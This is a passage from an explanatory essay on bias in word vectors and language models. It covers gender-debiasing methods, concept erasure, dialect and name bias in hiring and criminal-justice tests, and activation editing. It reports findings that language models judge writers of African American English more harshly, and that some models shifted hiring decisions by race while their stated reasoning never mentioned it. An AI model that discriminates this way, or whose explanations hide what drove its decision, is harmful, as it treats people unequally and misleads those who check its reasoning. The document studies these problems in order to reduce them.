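The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, permits but regulates "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, which would probably cover a model like Smart Check. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must document where the data came from and what they assume the data measure. They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. If they can't detect and correct these biases any other way, they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards.

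Amsterdam did much of this voluntarily. Its weakest point under Article 10 would probably have been representativeness, because it trained the model on people whom caseworkers already suspected. The article doesn't specify which measure of fairness a developer should use, so another city that followed it would still have to choose one, as Amsterdam did.

Under the original act, Article 10 would begin to apply to systems of this kind on 2 August 2026, but those that public authorities were already using had until August 2030. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

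## Removing gender from word vectors

Amsterdam's developers could leave nationality out of their model because it was a separate column in their data, but text has no separate column for gender. A program that learns from text usually starts by turning each word into a *word vector* (also called a word embedding), a list of perhaps 300 numbers learned from the words that appear near that word. No single number records gender, but researchers found gender stereotypes in these vectors and tried to remove them with geometry. Because the method is a short formula, researchers can work out exactly what it removed and test what was left.

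### How a word gets its numbers

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues introduced a fast way to learn word vectors, which became known as word2vec, in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). It could process 1.6 billion words in less than a day. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) describes a version that learns by guessing a word's neighbours. In "the nurse checked the patient's chart", the input is "nurse", and the labels are nearby words such as "checked" and "patient". Each word's vector starts as random numbers, which the algorithm adjusts to improve the guesses. "Doctor" also appears near "patient" and "chart", so its vector moves towards that of "nurse". *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) shows from the training formula why words with similar contexts end up with similar vectors.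 The labels are the words people chose when they wrote the text, so nobody has to add them by hand.

Researchers usually compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one, it equals the *dot product*, which comes from multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Here is an invented example with two numbers per word.

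| Word | Vector | Cosine with "she" | Cosine with "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | −0.28 |
| he | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.28 | 1 |
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0 |
| engineer | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.96 |

The cosine of "nurse" and "she" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so in this example "nurse" is much closer to "she" than to "he".

### The association test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how much faster people pair words they associate, such as flower names and pleasant words, than words they don't. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) designed a similar test for word vectors. They applied it to vectors that another team had trained on 840 billion words of web text.

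The test starts with a score for a single word w, given two sets of comparison words A and B:

s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

If A contains only "she" and B only "he", "nurse" scores 0.96 and "engineer" scores −0.96 in the example above. To compare two sets of words X and Y, the test uses:

effect size = (average s over X − average s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y

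Caliskan and colleagues found that flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insects were in word vectors, with an effect size of 1.50 out of a maximum of 2. The effect size was 1.41 for European American names compared with African American names. They also reproduced three gender associations that psychologists had measured in people.

| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in word vectors |
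|---|---|---|
| Men's names with careers, women's names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male words with science, female words with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The sizes of the figures in the two columns can't be compared, because one test measures people and the other measures words. Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how large the differences are. If every word in X scored 0.01 and every word in Y scored −0.01, the effect size would be 2, the maximum. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias. The direction of the results is more trustworthy, because Caliskan and colleagues also found significant effects in every experiment with word2vec vectors trained on news articles.

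They then calculated how strongly the words for 50 occupations were associated with female words, and compared this with the share of American workers in each occupation who were women. The correlation was 0.90, so the vectors accounted for about 81% of the variation between occupations. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

An association between "nurse" and "she" therefore reflects fairly accurately who does the work, but it can still cause trouble when a program relies on it. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate at the time translated two Turkish sentences with this pronoun as "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". Across the 50 occupations, the word vector's gender association almost perfectly predicted the pronoun in the translation.

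### Prejudice and ordinary meaning

The preferences for flowers over insects and for European American names came from the same training on the same text, and the same formula gave them similar scores. The scores don't show that one is a harmless taste and the other a prejudice. Caliskan and colleagues argue that people have to make this distinction, and that it depends on the use. The association between jobs and gender would be harmful in a program that ranks job applicants, but useful to a historian estimating from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work. Some cases are disputed whatever the use. For example, the vectors also reproduced a stigma against people with mental illnesses compared with people with physical illnesses, and the researchers asked who should decide whether to correct it.

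They concluded that "bias is meaning" and were sceptical of attempts to remove it from the vectors. They would rather have a program keep the association and learn separate rules about how to act, much as a person can know that most nurses are women and still judge a male applicant fairly.

Their argument about the scores is convincing, since no cosine threshold could separate prejudice from knowledge. But the slogan is stronger than the evidence justifies. Someone can understand what a nurse does without knowing how many nurses are women, so at least some associations seem separable from meaning in principle. Whether anyone can separate them in practice depends on how well the removal methods work.

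### Projecting gender out

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) proposed the best-known method for removing gender from word vectors. They studied word2vec vectors trained on Google News, where many of the writers were professional journalists. Differences between these vectors can express relationships. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", or "homemaker" from "computer programmer". The researchers generated 150 pairs of words related in the same way as "she" and "he", and asked ten crowd workers whether each pair reflected a stereotype. For 29 pairs, including nurse and surgeon, at least five of the ten said it did.

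The vector for "nurse" is closer to the female words, even though "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", because people often leave common assumptions unsaid. Counting phrases would therefore not have revealed the association.

The method first finds a *gender direction*, g. In the two-number example, "she" minus "he" is (1.6, 0), which becomes g = (1, 0) when shortened to length one. Real word pairs give slightly different directions, partly because words have other uses ("man the station"). The researchers therefore took ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, and calculated the direction that best summarised their differences.

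The next step removes this direction from a word's vector v:

new v = v − (v·g)g

The dot product v·g measures how far the word leans towards the female end. For "nurse", v = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (1, 0), so:

- v·g = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6
- (v·g)g = (0.6, 0)
- new v = (0.6, 0.8) − (0.6, 0) = (0, 0.8)

Mathematicians call this a *projection*. The researchers then stretch the vector back to length one, which gives (0, 1). Its cosine with both "she" and "he" is now 0.6. "Engineer" ends up at (0, 1) too, because the example has only one other direction. Real vectors have 299 others in which the two words can still differ.

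A final step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only in gender, which makes "babysit" equally close to both. But "grandfather" can also mean to exempt something, such as an existing business, from a new rule. "Grandmother" doesn't have this meaning, and the adjusted vectors lose the distinction.

The projection removes gender from any word it is applied to, even "mother" or "father", so someone has to list the words that should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female" and "husband", went through the results by hand and kept 218 words. They then trained a classifier on this list to extend it to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the full set, and treated the rest as neutral. The researchers call the choice of words subjective and discuss hard cases such as "rabbi", which usually refers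 to a man although some congregations have female rabbis, and "nursing", which can mean a profession or breastfeeding.

The method worked well by the researchers' own measures. The share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 fell from 19% to 6%. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the new ones completed it with "physician". Scores on three standard tests of vector quality changed by at most 0.4 points out of 100.

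The researchers also looked for *indirect bias*, associations between neutral words that arise from gender. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. After the projection, "receptionist" moved down the list of jobs closest to "softball". They acknowledged having no independent measure of how much indirect bias there should have been, so this was only a promising example.

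### Recovering gender from the neighbours

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the projection had removed the indirect associations. They pointed out that it leaves most pairs of words about as similar as before. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

We can see how this can happen by adding a third number to the earlier example, such as one that reflects how often a word appears near words about helping people.

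| Word | Before projection | After projection | Cosine with "nurse", before | Cosine with "nurse", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1 |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| engineer | (−0.6, 0.64, −0.48) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.18 | 0.28 |
| captain | (−0.6, 0.48, −0.64) | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −0.36 | 0 |

The first number is now 0 for every word, but the third is positive for the two jobs that leaned female and negative for the two that leaned male. The third number therefore acts as a proxy for gender, just as the postcode acted as a proxy for group after the bank deleted its group column.

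Gonen and Goldberg found the same pattern in the real vectors. They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly female and the 500 that had leaned most strongly male, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words and tested it on 4,000 others, and counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male or female.

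| Test | Original vectors | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Words whose cluster matched their original gender lean | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| New words whose original lean the classifier identified | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation between a word's original lean and that of its neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 |

Guessing would score 50% on the first two tests. The researchers also tested a method by Zhao and colleagues, which trains new vectors to put most of the gender information into one number that users can drop. The clusters still matched in 85.6% of cases, and the classifier was right 96.53% of the time.

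These percentages don't measure how much prejudice remained. The words that leaned most strongly female included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most strongly male included "teammates" and "knee surgery". An algorithm could sort many such words by subject, and few people would want to remove the connection between "teammates" and other sporting words. But the results are relevant to Gonen and Goldberg's concern about what a later model could do with the vectors. A résumé classifier trained on biased decisions could learn to favour some words that lean male, then also favour others that weren't in its training data.

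The results also weaken the evidence that gender can be removed with almost no loss of quality. The vectors may have kept their quality because the projection changed them so little.

### Erasure with a guarantee

Removing a plausible gender direction found from ten pairs of words did not guarantee that gender was gone. Later researchers studied *concept erasure*, which means changing vectors so that predictors of a specified kind can't recover a chosen attribute. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved what this requires for linear predictors, which multiply each number in a vector by a weight, then add the results and a constant.

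They proved that a linear predictor can do no better than giving everyone the same answer if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. "Better" here means a lower error by any convex measure, a class that includes the measures most commonly used in training. The "if" half has a short proof. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group equals its prediction for the group's average vector. With a convex measure, the group's average error is at least the error of that average prediction. So if every group has the same average vector, the predictor does no better than giving everyone its prediction for that vector.

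LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. Like the earlier method, it is a projection, but it uses examples labelled with the attribute to calculate what to remove, and it allows for correlations between the numbers in the vectors. The averages are guaranteed to be equal only for the data used to calculate the projection, and are approximately equal for new data.

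It also covers only linear predictors. Suppose one number in the vector is −1 for half the women, 1 for the other half, and 0 for all the men. The average is 0 for both sexes, so the data already satisfy the condition, but the rule "anyone with a 0 is a man" is always right. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear predictor without ruining the vectors is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

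Later experiments fit this conjecture. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase attributes such as smiling from vectors that four image models produced from photographs of faces. When predicting the erased attributes in new photographs, linear predictors averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, where 0.5 is guessing, while small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

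*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes protection against nonlinear predictors as "largely an open problem". Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) showed in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that several methods designed to provide this protection still left gender recoverable from short biographies. Their method reduces the statistical dependence between the vectors and gender, including nonlinear dependence, in many small steps. It kept more useful information than earlier methods at every level of erasure, and it lost less with vectors from more capable language models, which keep gender and other information more separate. This is good evidence of progress, but the tests used particular predictors, and a stronger one might still recover gender.

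### When the attribute goes with the task

Even a better algorithm can't always remove gender without losing something useful, because the same information may be about both. Suppose that of 100 women, 80 are nurses and 20 are surgeons, while of 100 men, 20 are nurses and 80 are surgeons. Each person's vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and the second is 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men.

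Deleting the second number isn't enough, because the first still averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. A linear eraser has to remove that difference too. The only linear combination of the two numbers with the same average for women and men is the first minus 0.6 times the second, or a multiple of it.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Surgeons | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

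The distance between a female nurse and a male surgeon, the two most common kinds of people in the example, has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. If the numbers were noisy, as they are in real data, a model would now confuse the two more often. Making the averages for men and women equal overall also created a difference between them within each job. Female nurses now have 0.7 and male nurses have 1.3, so anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can tell the person's sex from the number.

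He and colleagues proved that this conflict is general when the task and the attribute each have two values and are associated. If the vectors keep any linear information about the task, they can't hide the attribute from linear predictors both overall and among people with the same task label. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for risk scores.

In the original LEACE experiments, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from vectors of short biographies, then used the vectors to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the altered vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement. This may be partly because the gap compares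 men and women within the same profession, and erasing gender overall does not guarantee that it is erased within each profession.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a limit that also applies to nonlinear methods. After perfect erasure, the vectors can keep at most the information they originally held beyond the concept. If they held 10 bits and the concept accounted for one, at most nine could remain. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible vectors and that no vector appears in more than one group. Even then, the maximum may not be achievable. The limit concerns only the amount of information, so losing even one bit could remove the distinction between nurses and surgeons.

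*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a simulation in which erasing a concept left unrelated information almost intact. Information related to the concept degraded steadily as that relationship grew stronger, and keeping all of it would have restored the concept. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves a similar limit for removing concepts from image generators.

He and colleagues measured how much hiding an attribute worsens predictions, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had treatment. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, a linear predictor's score for detecting collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated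 became harder to detect than untreated ones. Someone who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with a score of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before LEACE.

The researchers then equalised the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. The diagnosis score recovered to 0.865, and for someone who knew the diagnosis, the tube was about as hard to detect as before (0.767). This version deliberately keeps the overall association between tubes and collapsed lungs, on the view that anyone allowed to know the diagnosis may also draw conclusions from it. To use it, a hospital has to decide in advance what the vectors are for. People who publish word vectors for general use can't do that, because the same vectors might help one person rank job applicants and another study old job advertisements.

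## Language models that judge people

Like published word vectors, language models can be used in ways their developers never planned, including rating job applicants. They are also the nearest thing to the universal correlation web that Giles and Cliff Hooker described, which was meant to avoid the problems of choosing data. Researchers can test whether such broad training avoids those problems by asking language models to judge people and checking which details change the answers.

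### What developers still choose

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The text itself supplies the labels, as it does for word vectors. Many developers then adjust the model with *human feedback*. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

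Developers choose which text to collect, what to filter out and whose ratings to use. These choices affect how a model handles African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the dialect makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and filters remove it disproportionately. A filter that kept only text resembling edited prose would have this effect even if its designers had never thought about dialect. Reward models also tend to give lower scores to texts in the dialect, so training on human feedback can push a model further towards standard English.

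Training on unfiltered web text would not avoid the problem, because the web contains plenty of open racism and a model trained to predict that text would learn to reproduce it. Broader data also give a model more proxies for race. It can infer a person's likely race from a first name, a college or a turn of phrase, and nobody can list all these clues in advance.

### The same message in two dialects

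*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 12 language models judged people by how they wrote. The models dated from 2019 to 2023 and included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", which was translated as "I am so happy when I wake up".

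They put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue it with various adjectives. Only the dialect differed between a tweet and its translation, so if "lazy" had a probability of 0.2% after the tweet and 0.1% after the translation, the model associated laziness with the dialect. Unpaired tweets by different people gave similar results.

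For comparison, the researchers asked the models directly about African Americans. The preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the top five adjectives for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, and for its successor GPT-3.5.

| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
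| Asked about African Americans | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Given text in African American English | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

Human feedback made the open stereotypes complimentary but left the adjectives for the dialect just as unpleasant. On the researchers' measure of stereotype strength, the score for open stereotypes fell from 0.135 to −0.119. The score for dialect went from 0.153 to 0.187, a change that could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback widens the gap between open and hidden prejudice. It did in this pair of models, but because the open stereotypes improved. The data don't show that feedback made the dialect prejudice worse.

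One explanation for language models' prejudice against African American English is that developers remove only the racism they know about. Filtering and human feedback reduce open racism, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that would train a model to treat speakers of African American English and standard American English equally. The web also includes "mock ebonics", or parodies of the dialect, and models learn from these as well as from real speech.

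Dialect also affected the models' decisions. The models associated African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with psychologist, professor and economist. In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for defendants who used African American English and 22.8% for those who used standard English.

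These figures don't predict real verdicts, since courts don't decide cases based on tweets, but dialect alone changed the models' choices. Further experiments with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general bias against nonstandard writing couldn't explain the results.

The researchers also describe the models' stereotypes as more negative than any ever recorded in people, but the people and the models were given different kinds of test. The studies of people, the first in 1933, openly asked them to pick adjectives for African Americans, while the models were responding to a dialect. An indirect test might also have drawn more negative answers from people.

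### Passing a direct test and failing an indirect one

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar gap without using dialect. GPT-4 did well on standard tests of bias. When a question gave too little information to show which of two people had done something, 98% of the time it correctly answered that it couldn't tell.

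The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test. They gave each model a shuffled list of words and asked it to write one of two group words after each. In one response, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of seven humanities words and "boy" after five of seven science words. The score is:

bias = share of "girl" answers given to humanities + share of "boy" answers given to science − 1 = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

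A balanced response scores 0 and a fully stereotyped one scores 1. In one response, GPT-4 had to choose between "black" and "white" and wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which scores 1. This may partly come from the ordinary use of "black" for bad things unrelated to people. When the test used names of African origin instead, the models' bias was smaller but still present. Across eight models trained with human feedback, Bai and colleagues found significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

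Researchers have also asked language models to make decisions about people. In one test, models including GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. An unbiased model would give Julia the wedding workshop half the time, but most of the models gave it to her more often.

GPT-4 showed less bias when asked about one person at a time. It agreed that a female student should study science 91% of the time, and that she should study humanities 100% of the time.

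The researchers report that a higher word-association score went with more biased decisions. However, for this comparison GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its first answer may have influenced its second.

### Whether newer models still do this

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word-association test on newer models, using 15 of the stereotypes. It ran the test with and without *reasoning*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

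| Average bias score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop. The Claude comparison is cleaner because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. Reasoning did not reduce associations with no social meaning, such as the one between the word "cause" and unpleasant things. This suggests that reasoning helps some models apply what their developers taught them about stereotypes, rather than weakening associations in general. Apsel and Jones add that the lower scores might be specific to this test, and that bias could still appear in other ways.

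Other indirect tests still find bias. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tested eight models whose weights anyone can download on questions that gave too little information to answer. All eight relied more on stereotypes when the question hinted at a person's group than when it named the group. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had a higher bias score than some much smaller models. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites earlier work in which open bias fell and indirect bias rose as models grew.

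The evidence on dialect is more uniform. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. The models read short self-introductions in standard English and African American English and answered questions such as whether the writer was hireable. All 19 answered yes less often for African American English, by 30.5 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 14 of them. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rated 81% of the writers hireable when they used standard English and 54% when they used African American English.

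The method partly explains the size of this gap. Törnberg used only 15 pairs of introductions and produced the dialect versions by applying grammatical rules to standard English. The models had to answer yes if something was more likely than not, so a model whose estimate fell from 55% to 45% would switch from yes to no. Each batch could also contain both dialects, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when models compared texts directly than when they rated them separately. But none of this explains why the gap was in the same direction for all 19 models.

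A later study, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), found that ten models associated more negative housing-related adjectives with African American English and a Nigerian vernacular than with standard American English. In some contexts the models favoured standard Nigerian English, although it signals the same nationality and race as the vernacular. The models therefore seem to respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to its speakers' race.

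Hofmann and colleagues' main result thus still held for widely used models in early 2026, even though they were trained on far more text than the oldest models in the original study. Bai and colleagues' result also held for models that answered without reasoning, but reasoning weakened it considerably in OpenAI's models and Claude.

### When only the name changes

A name is a more obvious clue to race than a dialect, and recent tests with names often find a preference for Black applicants. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted an experiment that economists have long used on employers. They created 24,024 pairs of applicants for real American jobs, with identical profiles in each pair except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. They asked 14 models whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview, and tested 13 of the models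 for gender bias in a similar way.

| Model | Race gap in invitations | Gender gap in invitations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.1 points in favour of White names | 1.9 points in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | Not significant | 5.8 points in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 1.0 point in favour of Black names | 2.1 points in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | Not significant | Not significant |

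These gaps come from a small share of the decisions. GPT-3.5 gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of the pairs. In the rest, it chose the White name 953 times and the Black name 443 times, a difference equal to 2.1% of all pairs. In an earlier field experiment, 108 large American companies favoured White names by 1.6 percentage points.

No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names or men. The largest racial gap was in a small Llama model, which favoured Black names by 3.0 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overcorrected it and later moved closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and didn't vary how the models were trained. They don't count the reversal as a success, because a screener that favours either group treats applicants unequally.

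Törnberg also tested the same 19 models with names. All of them rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 points on average, although the gap was not statistically significant for any single model. But 18 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily check. An employer who tested only names might conclude that a model slightly favours Black applicants, and miss a much larger penalty for applicants who write in African American English.

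### Why the tests disagree

The two studies used different models and asked different questions. Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to match a Black candidate and a White candidate to an executive job and a secretarial job, and it tended to give the White candidate the executive job. Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no about one applicant at a time. A model could invite Black and White applicants equally often and still match them to different jobs.

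*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in job adverts led some models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit put those candidates at a disadvantage. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the effects of test design are comparable in size to the demographic bias itself. A figure such as 2.1 points therefore describes how a model behaved with a particular prompt, and an employer who uses another prompt may get a different result.

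*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examined how the results of a bias test change when the test is more like real hiring. Earlier studies had found that an instruction, such as a reminder that race and gender must not influence the decision, could almost eliminate bias. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions in simple prompts and got the same result. They then kept the instructions and added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

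GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each developed a racial gap of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates when given details about Meta. In Mistral Small, an open-weight model, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Someone checking the explanations for discrimination would have found no sign of it. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

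Meta's description of its culture contains phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the preference, but the bias remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted them. This seems to conflict with the finding that inclusive language in job adverts matters. Both findings may be right, since the two studies used different models and prompts, but an employer would have trouble predicting which details will cause a problem.

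### Editing the model from inside

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the numbers inside the model instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called an *activation*. Their edit resembles the projection that removed gender from word vectors, but it moves activations to a neutral point instead of to zero. For race, it works as follows:

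1. Run the model on short artificial scenarios about Black and White people, and calculate the average activation for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get a race direction. Divide each number in it by how much that number normally varies, so that the most variable ones don't dominate, then scale the direction to length one.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along this direction, and find the midpoint.
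4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation to the midpoint along this direction and leave the rest of it unchanged.

The last step is:

new v = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the activation, u is the race direction and b is the midpoint. Suppose the White average along the direction is 3 and the Black average is 1, so the midpoint is 2. An activation at 2.7 moves down by 0.7, and one at 1.2 moves up by 0.8, so both end up at 2. The older method would move both to 0, which may be far from anything the model normally produces. In early trials, moving activations to zero left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

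The edit requires access to a model's internal numbers, so the researchers used four open-weight models. They removed the race and gender directions together and tested the models on real résumés, which were quite unlike the artificial scenarios. Gaps of up to 11 percentage points in interview rates fell to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all cases.

The edit also worked when a college was the only clue to race. The models had favoured résumés listing an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over those listing one from Georgetown or Emory. The edit greatly reduced this preference, although the scenarios used to find the race direction did not rely on colleges. This is good evidence that the direction captures more than a list of names.

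To see what else the edit changed, Karvonen and Marks gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects.

| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The edit had a tiny negative side effect on two models and a noticeable one on the smallest. In settings where the models had shown no bias, it changed the overall share of applicants they accepted by at most 1.8 percentage points.

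Other internal edits have had mixed results. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier method by Nguyen and Tan roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but worked poorly when the prompt changed. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested preferred to continue African American English text in standard English. Adding a dialect direction to the models' activations changed this preference more than instructions or extra training did. This supports the idea that internal edits can work where instructions fail, but it doesn't replicate Karvonen and Marks's result because the experiment didn't involve hiring.

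### What the edit leaves in place

Karvonen and Marks changed how four models responded to race and gender in a set of hiring prompts. They did not try to remove all information about these attributes, and they note that an edited model might still associate nurses with women. Even when interview rates are equal, the activations might still contain information about race that a small neural network could recover, as happened with the image vectors.

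The edit also works only on attributes somebody has thought of. Karvonen and Marks compared Black with White candidates and men with women, so their results don't show whether an applicant's age, disability or dialect would still affect the decision. To cover dialect, someone would have to decide that it shouldn't count, collect examples of it and test the model again.

Even for gender, the experiment tests only one kind of fairness. Suppose a model prefers applicants without a career break, and women in the applicant pool have had more breaks than men. Identical résumés from Julia and Ben would get the same answer after the edit, so the model would pass the test. It could still reject more women than men because of the breaks, and the employer would have to decide whether a break is a good reason to reject someone.

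## Why data alone cannot show how biased they are

Researchers could test whether a name changed a language model's decision because they had written both versions of the résumé. Most records about people exist in only one version. If a clinic misses half of one group's illnesses, its files look the same as those of a clinic whose patients in that group are healthier. Researchers need information from outside the files to tell the two clinics apart.

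### One set of records, three situations

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients from each of two groups, and its files list 300 patients in group A and 150 in group B as having high blood pressure. Nobody is on the list by mistake, but doctors may have missed some cases. At least three situations would produce these files.

| | Records complete | Half of B's cases missed | Cases missed in both groups |
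|---|---|---|---|
| True cases, A and B | 300 and 150 | 300 and 300 | 375 and 375 |
| Share recorded, A and B | 100% and 100% | 100% and 50% | 80% and 40% |
| Recorded cases, A and B | 300 and 150 | 300 and 150 | 300 and 150 |
| Model's predictions, A and B | 30% and 15% | 30% and 15% | 30% and 15% |

A learning algorithm receives the same 2,000 rows each time, so with the same settings it returns the same model. Testing can't show whether the records are complete, because the held-back rows come from the same files. The model is calibrated to the records in every column, but it is right about the patients only if those records are complete.

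The general relationship, when there are no false records, is:

recorded rate = true rate × recording rate

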